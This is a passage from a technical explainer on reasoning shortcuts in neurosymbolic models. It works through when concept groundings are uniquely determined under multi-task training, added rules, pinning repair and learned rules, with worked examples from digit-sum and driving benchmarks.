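Gaps in the data cause a related problem for unrestricted extractors. Suppose only 000, 001, 011 and 111 ever occur, and the tasks are again parity and majority. Each of the four has its own pair of labels, but the network can also output combinations that never occur in the data. It may map 001 to any of the three combinations with one 1, and 011 to any of the three with two, so 3 × 3 = 9 groundings fit. The tasks therefore have to separate each combination in the training set from every other combination the network could output, not just from the others in the training set.

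### Why checking swaps is not enough

Takemura and colleagues ask when a set of rules determines the grounding uniquely, without assuming complete data. In most of their analysis, the network has as many outputs as there are concept values, and each value must occur exactly once. They call the rules discriminative if swapping two concept values never turns one grounding that fits the rules into another that fits. Uniqueness requires this property because swapping two values in the intended grounding always produces a different grounding, and if that one also fitted, the intended grounding would not be the only one.

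It is not sufficient, however. Their counterexample has three outputs, which should read 0, 1 and 2. One rule requires the second output to be one more than the first, and another requires the third to be one more than the second, where counting wraps around so that 0 follows 2. There are six ways to assign the three values:

| Reading | Direction | Fits the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | up | yes (intended) |
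| 1, 2, 0 | up | yes |
| 2, 0, 1 | up | yes |
| 0, 2, 1 | down | no |
| 1, 0, 2 | down | no |
| 2, 1, 0 | down | no |

Swapping two values always turns a reading that counts up into one that counts down, so no swap fits. Rotating all three values keeps the direction, and both rotations fit. A developer who checked only for confusions between pairs of values, such as 0 and 1, would find nothing wrong, even though two of the three possible training outcomes misread every output.

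Takemura and colleagues' example with four outputs, where the outer two and the inner two must each sum to 3, has a different weakness. The rules fall into two parts that share no outputs, so nothing relates how one pair is read to how the other is read. Here the swap test does detect a problem, because swapping 1 and 2 still satisfies the rules. The paper attributes all eight groundings to swaps within the two parts, but the list in its extended version shows that four of them also exchange values between the parts.

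Adding a rule that links the two parts can still leave a shortcut. Suppose the first two outputs must also sum to 1. Six of the eight groundings then fail, but the reading 1, 0, 3, 2 survives alongside the intended 0, 1, 2, 3. The outer outputs still sum to 1 + 2 = 3, the inner ones to 0 + 3 = 3, and the first two to 1 + 0 = 1. This shortcut exchanges both 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. Either exchange alone would break a rule, so the swap test no longer reveals any shortcut. Adding the task of deciding whether the first output is larger than the second would remove this one.

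The restriction to one-to-one readings can hide shortcuts as well. Takemura and colleagues state that it loses no generality when the question is whether any shortcuts exist, but one of their own examples contradicts this. MNIST-Half, a benchmark with the digits 0 to 4, contains only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The intended reading is the only one-to-one reading that fits these sums, but two readings that merge digits also fit. One reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and the other reads them as 4, 1 and 2. Ordinary training on labels does not prevent a network from merging digits in this way.

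### A trivial symmetry group

A more thorough test would check all permutations of the concept values, not only swaps. Takemura and colleagues count a permutation as a symmetry if it turns every grounding that fits into one that also fits. If the only such permutation is the one that changes nothing, the symmetry group is trivial. But even a trivial group doesn't guarantee that only one grounding fits, because a permutation can turn one fitting grounding into another without being a symmetry of the whole set.

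The three outputs that count upwards illustrate this. A third task that asks whether the first output is 2, with the label "no", removes the reading 2, 0, 1 and leaves 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 0. Rotating the values by one step turns 0, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 0, but it turns 1, 2, 0 into 2, 0, 1, which no longer fits. Rotating by two steps turns 0, 1, 2 into 2, 0, 1. Only the identity permutation keeps both readings within the set, so the group is trivial, yet one of the two readings is still a shortcut that the original symmetry had allowed.

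This can't happen on complete data. If a relabeling preserves all the labels, applying it after any other grounding that fits gives a grounding that also fits, because the first grounding's output is always a combination in the data. When combinations are missing, developers have to look for a second grounding directly. Takemura and colleagues name two properties that seem to help, rules that connect all the outputs and rules strong enough to fix their values, but whether the two together guarantee uniqueness is an open problem.

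### Choosing a task that splits a cell

A useful extra task distinguishes concepts that the existing tasks treat alike. To find one, developers can list the cells that still have several members and ask which real decision depends on the difference between those members. For the car and the ambulance, the remaining cell contains a pedestrian with a red light and a pedestrian without one. Suppose a delivery robot crosses the road at the same junction whenever the cars have a red light. Its rule separates the two scenes, and only the intended grounding fits the labels from all three vehicles. The robot's decision amounts to a label for the red light, but the label comes from its driving log, so nobody has to mark images.

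Similar tasks are often the easiest to collect, and they tend to share symmetries. Cars from different manufacturers may provide many data sets, but if the cars all stop for the same two reasons, their labels divide the concept combinations into the same cells. A second task should therefore come from someone who uses the concepts for a different purpose. It doesn't have to be difficult or rule out many groundings on its own.

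Sometimes no such task is available, and some cells keep several members. For these cases, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, propose a way to make the model express uncertainty about concepts that the labels can't determine. Homotopy type theory is a branch of mathematics that tracks the ways two objects can count as the same. The relevant part here is the group of relabelings that leave the output of the rules unchanged. Values that these relabelings can turn into one another form an orbit. The labels give no reason to prefer any member of an orbit, but training still picks one. They trained 20 networks on the parity of two bits, where exchanging 0 and 1 preserves every label, and 55% of the networks learned the bits the wrong way round.

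One remedy is to average the network's probabilities after training over the group of digit permutations that leave the label unchanged. In one experiment, the images showed digits from 0 to 5, and the label indicated only whether the digit was in {0}, {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. The group has 2! × 3! = 12 members, and its orbits are these three sets. For digits other than 0, averaging reduced the mean gap between the networks' confidence and accuracy from 0.588 to 0.013, while label accuracy stayed at 99.6%. The averaged model still can't recognise a 4, but it gives 3, 4 and 5 equal probability instead of confidently predicting the wrong digit.

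Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf treat one knowledge base at a time, but their method carries over to joint training on the same inputs. The tasks then act as a single task with a list of labels, and the group to average over is the intersection of the tasks' groups. If a second label said whether the digit is even, it would separate 1 from 2 and 4 from 3 and 5. Only 3 and 5 would still share an orbit, and the group would shrink from 12 members to 2. Averaging over the old group would still give 1 and 2 equal probability and make the answers to the second task unreliable. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf measured the effect of a similar mistake, and label accuracy fell to 83.5% when they used a group that also mixed 0 with 1 and 2. A group that is too small does less harm, since it preserves label accuracy and only leaves the network overconfident about the digits it doesn't cover.

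The averaging is exact only if every relabeling in the group preserves the labels on every input. On incomplete data, a shortcut like the one that maps both 0 and 2 to 1 belongs to no group, so averaging over a group would neither reveal nor correct it.

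## When do extra rules in one knowledge base help?

A second task needs its own labels, which sometimes don't exist. Developers may still know something about the world that the knowledge base leaves out, for instance that a traffic light never shows red and green together. Adding this as a rule requires no labels, and it can remove shortcuts even if the fact is obvious to people. A rule can't remove any shortcuts if it already follows logically from the rest of the knowledge base.

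### Rules that already follow from the others

The car's rule entails a simpler one, "if there is a pedestrian, stop". Every combination of concepts and label that satisfies the car's rule also satisfies the simpler one, so adding the simpler rule excludes no further combinations. DeepProbLog's loss stays the same because it depends only on which combinations satisfy the rules.

A fuzzy-logic loss can change. The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues notes that logically equivalent rules may become different functions when translated into fuzzy logic. Suppose an image has the label "go", and the network gives "pedestrian" a truth value of p = 0.1 and "red light" a truth value of r = 0.1. The car's rule then has the truth value (1 − p)(1 − r) = 0.81, and the simpler rule has 1 − p = 0.9. If the fuzzy "and" multiplies truth values, the two rules together have the value

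**(1 − p)²(1 − r) = 0.729.**

Lowering p now raises the truth value at a rate of 1.62 instead of 0.9, while the rate for r falls from 0.9 to 0.81. Training therefore corrects false reports of pedestrians faster than false reports of red lights. This effect depends on how "and" is computed. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes several versions. The Gödel version takes the smaller of two truth values, so repeating a condition has no effect.

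The reweighting may influence which grounding the network learns, but it doesn't change which groundings fit, because the truth value is the same with or without the extra rule when p and r are 0 or 1. The same effect occurs in a probabilistic model if the entailed rule has its own loss term, as when training on both a digit sum and its parity.

### Never red and green together

The survey gives an example of a rule that is true of the world but doesn't follow from the car's rule. The extractor now reports three concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. The car's rule stays the same and doesn't mention green lights. Suppose the network has learned to report every pedestrian as a red light, and the developers add the rule that red and green never appear together.

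| In the scene | Network reports | Car's action | Red and green together? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| green light | green light | go (correct) | no |
| red light | red light | stop (correct) | no |
| pedestrian | red light | stop (correct) | no |
| pedestrian and red light | red light | stop (correct) | no |
| pedestrian and green light | red light and green light | stop (correct) | yes (forbidden) |

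Only the last scene exposes the shortcut. It contains a pedestrian and a green light, but the network outputs a red light and a green light, which the new rule forbids. If every pedestrian in the data crossed at a red light, the shortcut would never produce this combination, and the new rule would not remove the shortcut. Developers therefore need images of pedestrians crossing while cars have a green light, which are likely to be rare.

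How many shortcuts the new rule removes depends on the extractor. A per-item extractor looks at each object separately and names it "red light", "green light" or "pedestrian". It has to name green lights correctly, because the car goes when it sees only a green light. It can name red lights either "red light" or "pedestrian", and it can do the same with pedestrians, so four groundings fit the car's rule. The new rule removes the two that name pedestrians "red light". This leaves the intended grounding and a shortcut that names red lights "pedestrian". The shortcut survives because a red light never shares a scene with a green one, so misnaming it never produces the forbidden combination. An ambulance whose extractor learned this shortcut would stop for pedestrians, but also at every red light.

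An unrestricted extractor can still satisfy the new rule by reading a pedestrian at a green light as a red light alone. It can leave the green light unreported because no label depends on it. Six combinations of the three concepts are possible, two labeled "go" and four labeled "stop". If all six occur in the data, the network can read each "go" scene in two ways and each "stop" scene in six, which gives 2² × 6⁴ = 5,184 groundings. The new rule forbids two of the six "stop" readings, leaving 2² × 4⁴ = 1,024 groundings.

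These results are theoretical. In its overview of remedies, the survey lists knowledge base editing as untested on every group of benchmarks it covers.

### Only combinations that never occur

For the unrestricted extractor, adding more true rules cannot bring the count below 1,024. A true rule holds for every combination of concepts in the data, so if two of these combinations have the same label, the network can read either as the other without breaking the rule. This applies even to rules that involve the label, because the concepts determine the label. Extra rules can only remove readings in which the network outputs a combination that never occurs in the data. A second task can do more, because it can give different labels to combinations that do occur and share a label in the first task.

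Extra rules can still help a lot when the data have large gaps. If the only three-bit combinations that occur are 000, 001, 011 and 111, parity and majority together allow an unrestricted extractor nine groundings. The rule "a 1 is never followed by a 0" is true of these four combinations and false of the other four. Each of the four has a different pair of parity and majority labels, so adding the rule leaves only the intended grounding.

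Marconato and colleagues conclude that knowledge editing can't remove shortcuts from digit sums, because nobody can edit the rules of addition without changing what addition means. This is right if all 100 pairs of digits occur, since a true rule can't exclude any of them. With fewer pairs, developers can keep the rules of addition and add a rule that is true of the data. In the survey's two-pair example, a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2, the digits always differ by one. Adding this as a rule cuts the 60 groundings to 4. The developers would have to drop the rule before using the model on pairs that break it, such as a 2 with a 7, but they could keep the digit network.

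### Satisfying a rule without learning from it

A rule can exclude a shortcut in theory without changing what the network learns. Takemura and Inoue describe a digit classifier that has labels for every digit except 6. To make up for the missing labels, the developers add a rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 after a half turn. This would work if the network, trained on labeled 9s, also classified a rotated 6 as a 9, because the rule would then require a 6 for the original image. But a flexible network can learn to tell rotated images from upright ones and never classify a rotated image as a 9. The rule's condition is then always false, so the rule is satisfied whatever label the network gives the 6.

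Training can even favor this outcome. Let a be the probability of "9" for the rotated image and b the probability of "6" for the original. The probability that the rule holds, if the two predictions are independent, is

**1 − a(1 − b).**

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, this is 0.55. Lowering a raises it at a rate of 0.9, while raising b raises it at a rate of 0.5. The rate for b always equals a, so as a falls towards 0, training pushes the network less and less towards reporting a 6.

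Probabilistic models have another loophole. In the formula that the survey gives for models such as DeepProbLog, the probability of a label is

**p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) × the total probability of the concept combinations that satisfy K together with y,**

where Z makes the probabilities of all labels sum to 1. Suppose a scene has a pedestrian and a green light, and the network reports both with probability 1 but also reports a red light with probability 0.99. The forbidden combination of all three then has probability 0.99, and the correct one has 0.01. Only the correct one counts towards "stop", and Z is also 0.01, so "stop" gets a probability of 0.01/0.01 = 1. The loss is zero although the network is almost certain of something the rules forbid.

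The Semantic Loss doesn't divide by Z, so its penalty in the same case is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Developers who use the normalised formula can get the same penalty by treating the new rule as another task in joint training, with the label "satisfied" for every image.

### Knowledge complexity

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, propose a measure of how much a knowledge base tells the network about the concepts. For each training example, they count the concept combinations that conflict with its label. The knowledge complexity D is the expected value of this count:

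**D = E[number of concept combinations that the rules exclude, given the label y].**

With C combinations, D is at most C − 1, because the true combination never conflicts with the label. In the example with three concepts, C is 8. The label "go" excludes six combinations and "stop" excludes two, so if both labels are equally common, D = (6 + 2)/2 = 4. The rule about red and green lights excludes two more combinations for "stop", which raises D to (6 + 4)/2 = 5. A rule that the existing rules already entail excludes no more combinations, so D stays at 4.

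Yang and colleagues prove that if D is below C − 1 and the extractor is unrestricted, some network has zero label loss and an arbitrarily large concept loss. The concept loss is −ln of the probability the network gives the true combination. If several combinations lead to the correct label, the network can put almost all its probability on a wrong one, and the concept loss grows without limit as the true combination's probability approaches 0. Both 4 and 5 are below the maximum of 7, so the red and green rule doesn't change this result.

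They obtain a finite bound by restricting the extractor. Suppose that, for every input, the highest probability it gives to any combination is at most η times the lowest. The expected gap between concept loss and label loss is then at most

**½ ln(C − D) + ln η + ½ ln C.**

Raising D from 4 to 5 lowers the first term from 0.69 to 0.55. The last term alone is 1.04, so the rule improves the guarantee only slightly. The paper also proves a similar bound for extractors whose earlier training on labeled concepts keeps the probability of every wrong combination low.

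Knowledge complexity (D) is a rough guide to shortcuts, because it depends on how common each label is. If 90% of the images have the label "go", D is 5.6 even without the red and green rule. With the rule and equally common labels, D is only 5, although fewer groundings fit (1,024 instead of 5,184). D also ignores the architecture. For digit sums with all 100 pairs equally common, D is 93.3, below the maximum of 99, even though a per-item extractor has no shortcuts on these data.

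In experiments on digit sums, Yang and colleagues raised D by changing which sums the training data contained, not by adding rules. They built six datasets of 30,000 examples each. With Logic Tensor Networks, digit accuracy rose from 7% on the dataset with the lowest D to 39% on the one with the highest. DeepProbLog reached 53% on an intermediate dataset but 23% on the one with the highest D, a drop they attribute to unstable training.

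### Repair by pinning

The developers in these examples had to think of a useful rule themselves. Takemura and colleagues automate the search with a particular kind of rule, a pinning constraint, which fixes the correct concept for one network output. Their greedy repair algorithm starts from the rules and the intended grounding, then repeats these steps:

1. Search for a shortcut that fits all the current rules. If there is none, stop.
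2. Find an output on which this shortcut differs from the intended grounding.
3. Add a rule that pins this output to its correct value.

Each pin removes at least the shortcut that prompted it and always keeps the intended grounding. The process therefore ends with one grounding, which He and Li require for a task to be learnable.

In the example with four outputs, where the outer pair and the inner pair must each sum to 3, eight one-to-one groundings satisfy the rules. Pinning the second output to 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves two groundings. Pinning the first output to 0 then leaves one. The example needs two pins because no rule connects the outer pair to the inner pair. For the three outputs that count upwards and wrap around, one pin is enough because each output determines the next.

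Takemura and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight benchmarks, allowing groundings that merge concepts. They compared it with a random repair method and gave each method up to 100 rounds. Four benchmarks use handwritten digits (those with names beginning with MNIST), two use images of simple objects (Kandinsky and CLE4EVR), and two use driving scenes (BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA).

| Benchmark | Network outputs | Shortcuts before repair | Greedy repair | Random repair |
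| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 pin | 1 pin |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 1 pin | 1 pin |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 1 pin | 1 pin |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 2 pins | 2 pins |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 8 pins | 8 pins |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | failed | 7.1 pins on average, in 80% of runs |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | 21 pins | failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | failed | failed |

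On the digit benchmarks, one or two pins were enough for the rules to determine everything else. On BDD-OIA and Kandinsky, greedy repair had to pin every output, so the rules didn't reduce the number of pins needed.

The failures of greedy repair are hard to explain. The algorithm never pins the same output twice, because once an output is pinned, every remaining shortcut agrees with the intended grounding on it. It should therefore need at most 8 pins on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA, well within the 100 rounds. Takemura and colleagues suggest that each pin removes too few groundings on SDD-OIA, and they point to the hardness of finding a smallest repair, which greedy repair doesn't have to do. A problem in the implementation or the benchmark encoding seems more likely.

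The results for the larger benchmarks come from a few symbolic examples that Takemura and colleagues wrote by hand, not from the real training data. They wrote eight for each driving benchmark, four for CLE4EVR and two for Kandinsky, which they also cut from 18 concepts to 8. Real data would contain more combinations, which can rule out groundings but not add any, so BDD-OIA may need fewer than 21 pins in practice.

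### Is a pin just a concept label?

To enforce a pin such as "read every image of a 2 as 2", someone has to have marked at least some of the images that show a 2. In this respect, a pin is a concept label written as a logical rule. Developers can apply a rule such as "never red and green together" to every image without knowing what any of them shows.

But with the rules, labeling one concept can be enough to determine others. In MNIST-Half, three groundings fit the sums, and no two of them assign the same value to images of 2, 3 or 4. Labeling images of just one of these digits therefore lets the sums determine the other two. The fewer pins needed per output, the more the rules contribute. MNIST-Half needs one pin for five outputs, while the BDD-OIA repair used 21 for 21, which amounts to ordinary concept labeling.

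The analysis assumes that a pin holds for every image of a concept, but a label covers only one image. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) extend a few labels to the other images. Their network represents each image as a point in a space and averages the points of a concept's labeled examples to get a prototype. It then classifies other images by their distance from the prototypes, while the rules constrain the answers as usual. According to the survey, they prove that one labeled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as labeling every image, if images of different concepts form separate clusters. This assumption is plausible for digits, but less so for concepts without a distinctive appearance.

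Concept labels can also enter a knowledge base unnoticed. Takemura and Inoue propose a training method that links each network output to one logical statement, and credit this link with reducing shortcuts. They test it on problems including MNIST-Half, which has only four different sums. Their knowledge base for MNIST-Half includes the rule that if the sum is 6, the digits are 2 and 4, in that order. Addition would also allow 3 and 3, or 4 and 2. The other three sums have similar rules, so each sum label determines both digits. The knowledge complexity D is 22.5 for addition alone if the four sums are equally common, and 24 for these rules, which is the maximum for 25 pairs of digits. A network that satisfies the rules has to read the digits correctly, whatever training method is used.

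### When an added rule is false

A false rule can be more harmful than a missing one because it may exclude the intended grounding. Suppose every image shows a traffic light, and the developers want to stop the per-item extractor from labeling red lights "pedestrian". They add a rule that either red or green is always lit. This removes the shortcut, because mislabeling a red light would leave the scene with neither red nor green.

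But the new rule is false when the light is amber. Suppose an image shows an amber light and an empty road, and the car's rule labels it "go". The correct reading, with no red light, no green light and no pedestrian, breaks the new rule. The only permitted reading that leads to "go" is a lone green light, so every grounding that fits reads amber as green. The labels are all still correct, so the training error doesn't reveal the problem. Before the developers added the rule, the network could at least have learned the intended grounding.

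Yang and colleagues note that shortcuts become more severe when a knowledge base contains inaccurate rules. Even "never red and green together" is false at junctions where a green arrow lights up beside a red light. The verification step of Takemura and colleagues checks whether the intended grounding satisfies every rule and reports an error if it doesn't, but it can only test the examples that developers give it, and eight hand-written driving scenes could easily include no amber light. A safer test is to label the concepts in a random sample of real images and look for images that break the proposed rule.

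## What changes if the rules are learned as well?

Developers can't always write the rules themselves. A delivery company, for example, may have years of driving logs but be unable to state the rule its drivers follow. Developers can then have the model learn a separate rule for each task from the logs, while all the tasks share one concept extractor. Joint training guarantees much less in this case, because the learned rules can compensate for concepts the extractor gets wrong.

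Let φ be any one-to-one relabeling of the concept combinations. Suppose the extractor reports φ(g) whenever the true combination is g, and each task t learns a rule that undoes the relabeling and then applies the correct label map β_t. The predicted label is then

**β_t(φ⁻¹(φ(g))) = β_t(g) for every g and every task t,**

so every label is correct, however many tasks there are.

For example, the network might report every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. With written rules, the ambulance would drive at people and get its labels wrong. With learned rules, the ambulance learns to stop for the output named "red light", and the delivery robot learns to cross when the network reports a pedestrian. The car stops for either output, so its rule doesn't change. Any additional vehicle could adapt the same way.

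Extra tasks still rule out some misreadings when the rules are learned. If the extractor reports two scenes as the same combination of concept values, any rule must give them the same label, so a task that labels them differently rules out that misreading. A task with a freely learned rule can't rule out any other kind. The table compares given and learned rules for an unrestricted extractor when all four driving scenes occur.

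| Tasks | Groundings that fit written rules | Groundings that fit learned rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 27 | 108 |
| Car and ambulance | 4 | 48 |
| Car, ambulance and robot | 1 | 24 |

The 24 groundings in the last row are the 4! one-to-one relabelings of the four scenes, and no further task can remove any of them.

### Joint reasoning shortcuts

Some of these 24 groundings are nearly harmless. Bortolotti and colleagues judge the grounding and the learned rule as a pair. A pair has the intended semantics if each output corresponds to exactly one true concept and the learned rule compensates for any change in the concepts' order or the names of their values. Any other pair that predicts every training label correctly is a joint reasoning shortcut. Exchanging pedestrians and red lights is not a shortcut in this sense, since the outputs have no fixed names when nobody has written the rules.

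Two yes-or-no concepts can be assigned to two outputs in either order, and each output can be normal or inverted, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groundings have the intended semantics. The other 16 mix the concepts. In one of them, output A is on when there is a pedestrian, and output B is on when there is a pedestrian or a red light but not both. The car can learn to stop if either output is on, the ambulance to stop if A is on, and the robot to cross if exactly one output is on. All three are then always right, but no single output stands for a red light.

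In an appendix, Bortolotti and colleagues work out the best that joint training can do with learned rules. With complete data and enough tasks, the only groundings left are the one-to-one relabelings of whole combinations. N combinations have N! such relabelings, so two digits, which have 100 combinations, leave 100! groundings. They recommend training on several tasks as one possible remedy but don't test it.

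A per-item extractor can't mix concepts from different items. For digits, at most 10! = 3,628,800 one-to-one relabelings remain, and all of them have the intended semantics. If all pairs of digits occur, the sum of two digits rules out all other mappings, because no two pairs of equal digits have the same sum.

One of the networks that Bortolotti and colleagues trained on digit sums learned such a relabeling. Its addition table gives 8 for the outputs 0 and 0, and 7 for the outputs 0 and 1, so output 0 stands for the digit 4 and output 1 for the digit 3. Anyone who knows that the task is addition can decode all ten outputs this way without labeling any images, but they are then supplying the rule after training instead of before it. Someone who didn't know the rule would need labeled images of nine different digits, or labeled examples of 99 of the 100 pairs if the extractor were unrestricted.

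### How many more shortcuts are there?

Bortolotti and colleagues count shortcuts with given and learned rules on the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. With four digits and a per-item extractor, they find about 63 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 111,000 joint shortcuts when it is learned as well. A direct count for the digits 0 to 3 gives about half as many in each case, 31 and 55,296, so the ratio is nearly the same.

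This ratio exaggerates the difference. An extractor that reports only two of the four digits uses 4 of the 16 entries in the learned rule table. The other 12 can take any value, which turns one misreading into 2¹² = 4,096 joint shortcuts. When Bortolotti and colleagues count each group of such variants once, the total falls to about 127, twice the number for the given rule. The gap widens with more digits. With eight, the same method gives about 4.2 million joint shortcuts, 16 times as many as for the given rule.

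Given extremality, the identifiability theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues guarantees the intended semantics for tasks without joint shortcuts, and their single-task experiments are consistent with it. They trained a concept bottleneck model, which learns both concepts and rules, and matched its outputs to the true digits before scoring them. On digit sums, which have no joint shortcuts, the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.98 for labels and 0.99 for concepts. On the odd-or-even task, it was 0.90 for labels but only 0.09 for concepts. DeepProbLog, which was given the rule, scored 0.43 for concepts on that task, so supplying the rule didn't prevent shortcuts there either.

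Learned rules can also be wrong when the concepts are right. In another experiment, the training data for the odd-or-even task contained no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Even with labels for all the concepts, the model's F1 score on the missing pairs was 0.40. Also training the rule directly on the correct answers for digit combinations raised the score to 0.97. Unlike a written rule, a learned rule doesn't reliably cover combinations that never occur in training.

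### Limiting what each task can learn

The relabeling argument assumes that the rule learned for each task can undo φ. If the rules must be simple, they can undo fewer relabelings. Researchers in representation learning have studied this case mostly for continuous factors, such as an object's size or position. Their networks usually have a shared encoder, which acts as the concept extractor, and a separate linear predictor for each task.

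Let z be the vector of true factors and W_t the weights with which task t combines them. If the encoder outputs Lz instead of z, where L is any invertible matrix, the predictor can compensate:

**(W_t L⁻¹)(L z) = W_t z.**

More tasks can't remove this ambiguity, but they can rule out any greater ambiguity. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) proves that regression tasks determine the factors up to an invertible linear map if there are at least as many independent tasks as factors. Similarly, *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) finds that linear tasks can determine the space that the concepts span, but not which directions in that space are the concepts.

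In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) get a stronger result by assuming that each task depends on only a few factors. They require each learned predictor to use no more encoder outputs than the number of factors its task depends on. Suppose there are three factors, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and each task uses two. If the encoder produced z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ in place of z₁ and z₂, a task that depends on z₁ and z₃ would need three outputs instead of two, which the constraint forbids.

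The encoder then provably recovers every factor up to order and scale. The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, and for each factor, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the others. The weights must also vary from task to task. If the only tasks were to predict z₁ + z₂, z₂ + z₃ and z₁ + z₃, the encoder could output these three sums directly. Each predictor would then need only one output, so the constraint would not rule out this mixing.

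Lachapelle and colleagues tested a practical version on computer-generated images of simple shapes. It penalises predictors for using many outputs, and for some penalty strengths it recovered the factors well, even when the factors were strongly correlated. But the researchers warn that accuracy on held-out data doesn't help choose the strength, since encoders that mix the factors can predict just as well.

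Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, also assume that each task depends on an unknown subset of the factors. One of their tasks, deciding whether an image shows a big object on the left, depends only on size and horizontal position. They assume that the factors are independent, that no feature is duplicated, and that the subsets vary enough to single out each factor, for example because two tasks share only that one. Their result allows each factor to undergo its own transformation, so an output might equal the cube of an object's size. Unlike the theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues, it doesn't require knowing the number of factors. In their synthetic tests, a model trained without the sparsity and sharing penalties was about as accurate but mixed the factors much more. They expect real data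 to violate their assumptions.

The closest result for discrete concepts is in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026). Its extractor's outputs form blocks, with exactly one active unit in each. For each task, a linear readout of these units learns to predict the exact probability of a class, which is more informative than a yes-or-no label. If the tasks are varied enough and the network solves them perfectly for every combination of concept values, each block corresponds to one concept, and only the order of the blocks and of the values within them remains undetermined. For two yes-or-no concepts, this leaves the 8 groundings with the intended semantics and excludes the 16 that mix concepts. In the mixed example above, the robot had to detect that exactly one output was on, which a linear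 readout can't do.

The proof requires at least as many tasks as there are concept values in total, which is 25 for five concepts with five values each. In the experiments, 20 tasks were enough in the three of five runs that solved every task perfectly. This is probably because exactly one unit in each block is active, so four units determine the fifth, and the five blocks have only 20 independent units. With fewer than 20 tasks, training never reached perfect performance.

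Dropping the assumption of linear rules weakens the guarantee. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, make no assumption about the form of the rules and prove that a sparsity penalty can separate the factors relevant to a task from the irrelevant ones. In the car example, the penalty would separate pedestrians and traffic lights from billboards, but not from each other.

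### Writing the rules for only some tasks

If developers know the rules for some tasks but not for others, a grounding has to fit every known rule exactly. It also must not assign the same concepts to two scenes that have different labels in a task whose rule is learned.

Suppose the car's and the ambulance's rules are written and the robot's is learned. The two written rules leave four groundings, which differ in the concepts they assign to a lone pedestrian and to a pedestrian with a red light. The robot's labels rule out the two groundings that assign both scenes the same concepts. The intended grounding remains, and so does the one that swaps the two scenes, because the robot can learn to cross whenever the network reports exactly one of the two concepts. Limiting the robot to a linear rule would remove this last shortcut, as would writing its rule instead of learning it.

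On complete data, tasks with freely learned rules can't remove every shortcut that the written rules allow. If the written rules allow any shortcut, they also allow a one-to-one relabeling of the concepts, because rules that allow concepts to be merged also allow a swap. The learned rules can undo that relabeling, so it remains as a shortcut. The written rules therefore have to determine the concepts by themselves.

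When the training data lacks some combinations, a task with a learned rule can sometimes rule out shortcuts. In MNIST-Half, two shortcuts fit the four sums. One merges 2 with 4, and the other merges 1 with 3. Suppose the single-digit images are also labelled "A" for 0, 1 and 2 and "B" for 3 and 4. No rule could predict this label from either shortcut, so only the intended grounding would fit, even if the developers didn't know what "A" and "B" meant.

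Developers therefore don't need to write every rule, as long as the written ones exclude all the relabelings. If the extractor processes each item separately and the data include all pairs of digits, the rule for addition is enough. Any number of tasks with unknown rules can then share the extractor without changing how it labels the digits. Their learned rules would refer to correctly named digits, so people could read the rules and check what they give for combinations missing from the data.

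## What have experiments shown?

Marconato and colleagues tested joint training in the 2023 paper where they proved Proposition 4. Their benchmark, MNIST-AddMul, contains images of handwritten digits in only three pairings: 0 with 1, 0 with 2, and 1 with 3. They trained networks to predict the sum, the product, or both.

The experiment used 1,680 examples for training, 480 for validation and 240 for testing. A per-item extractor with ten outputs processed each image. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs, where 100 is perfect. Each cell lists the label score first, then the concept score.

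| Trained on | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Product | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

### Why the product alone misses the 2

Counting the shortcuts explains most of this table. As shown earlier, one shortcut satisfies these sums. It reads the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. Every digit is wrong, which is consistent with the concept scores of 0.

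The products require

α(0) × α(1) = 0, α(0) × α(2) = 0 and α(1) × α(3) = 3.

The last equation means that the network reads 1 and 3 either correctly or swapped. It must then read 0 as 0, but it can read 2 as any of the ten digits because the result is multiplied by 0. That makes 2 × 10 = 20 groundings. The paper's appendix gives 8, because it allows only four readings of the 2. But the extractor has ten outputs, and the appendix's own shortcut for the sums reads 3 as 4, which is not one of those four.

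The confusion matrices, which compare true digits with predicted ones, are consistent with this analysis. Networks trained with the Semantic Loss or Logic Tensor Networks never classified the 2 correctly, and their concept scores are close to the score for getting three of the four digits right. DeepProbLog classified only the 0 correctly, as it would if it swapped 1 and 3 and also misclassified the 2.

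Only the intended grounding fits both tasks. The shortcut that fits the sums gives the 0 and the 2 a product of 1 instead of 0, and the sums resolve the two ambiguities that the products leave. All three methods learned the intended grounding when trained on both tasks.

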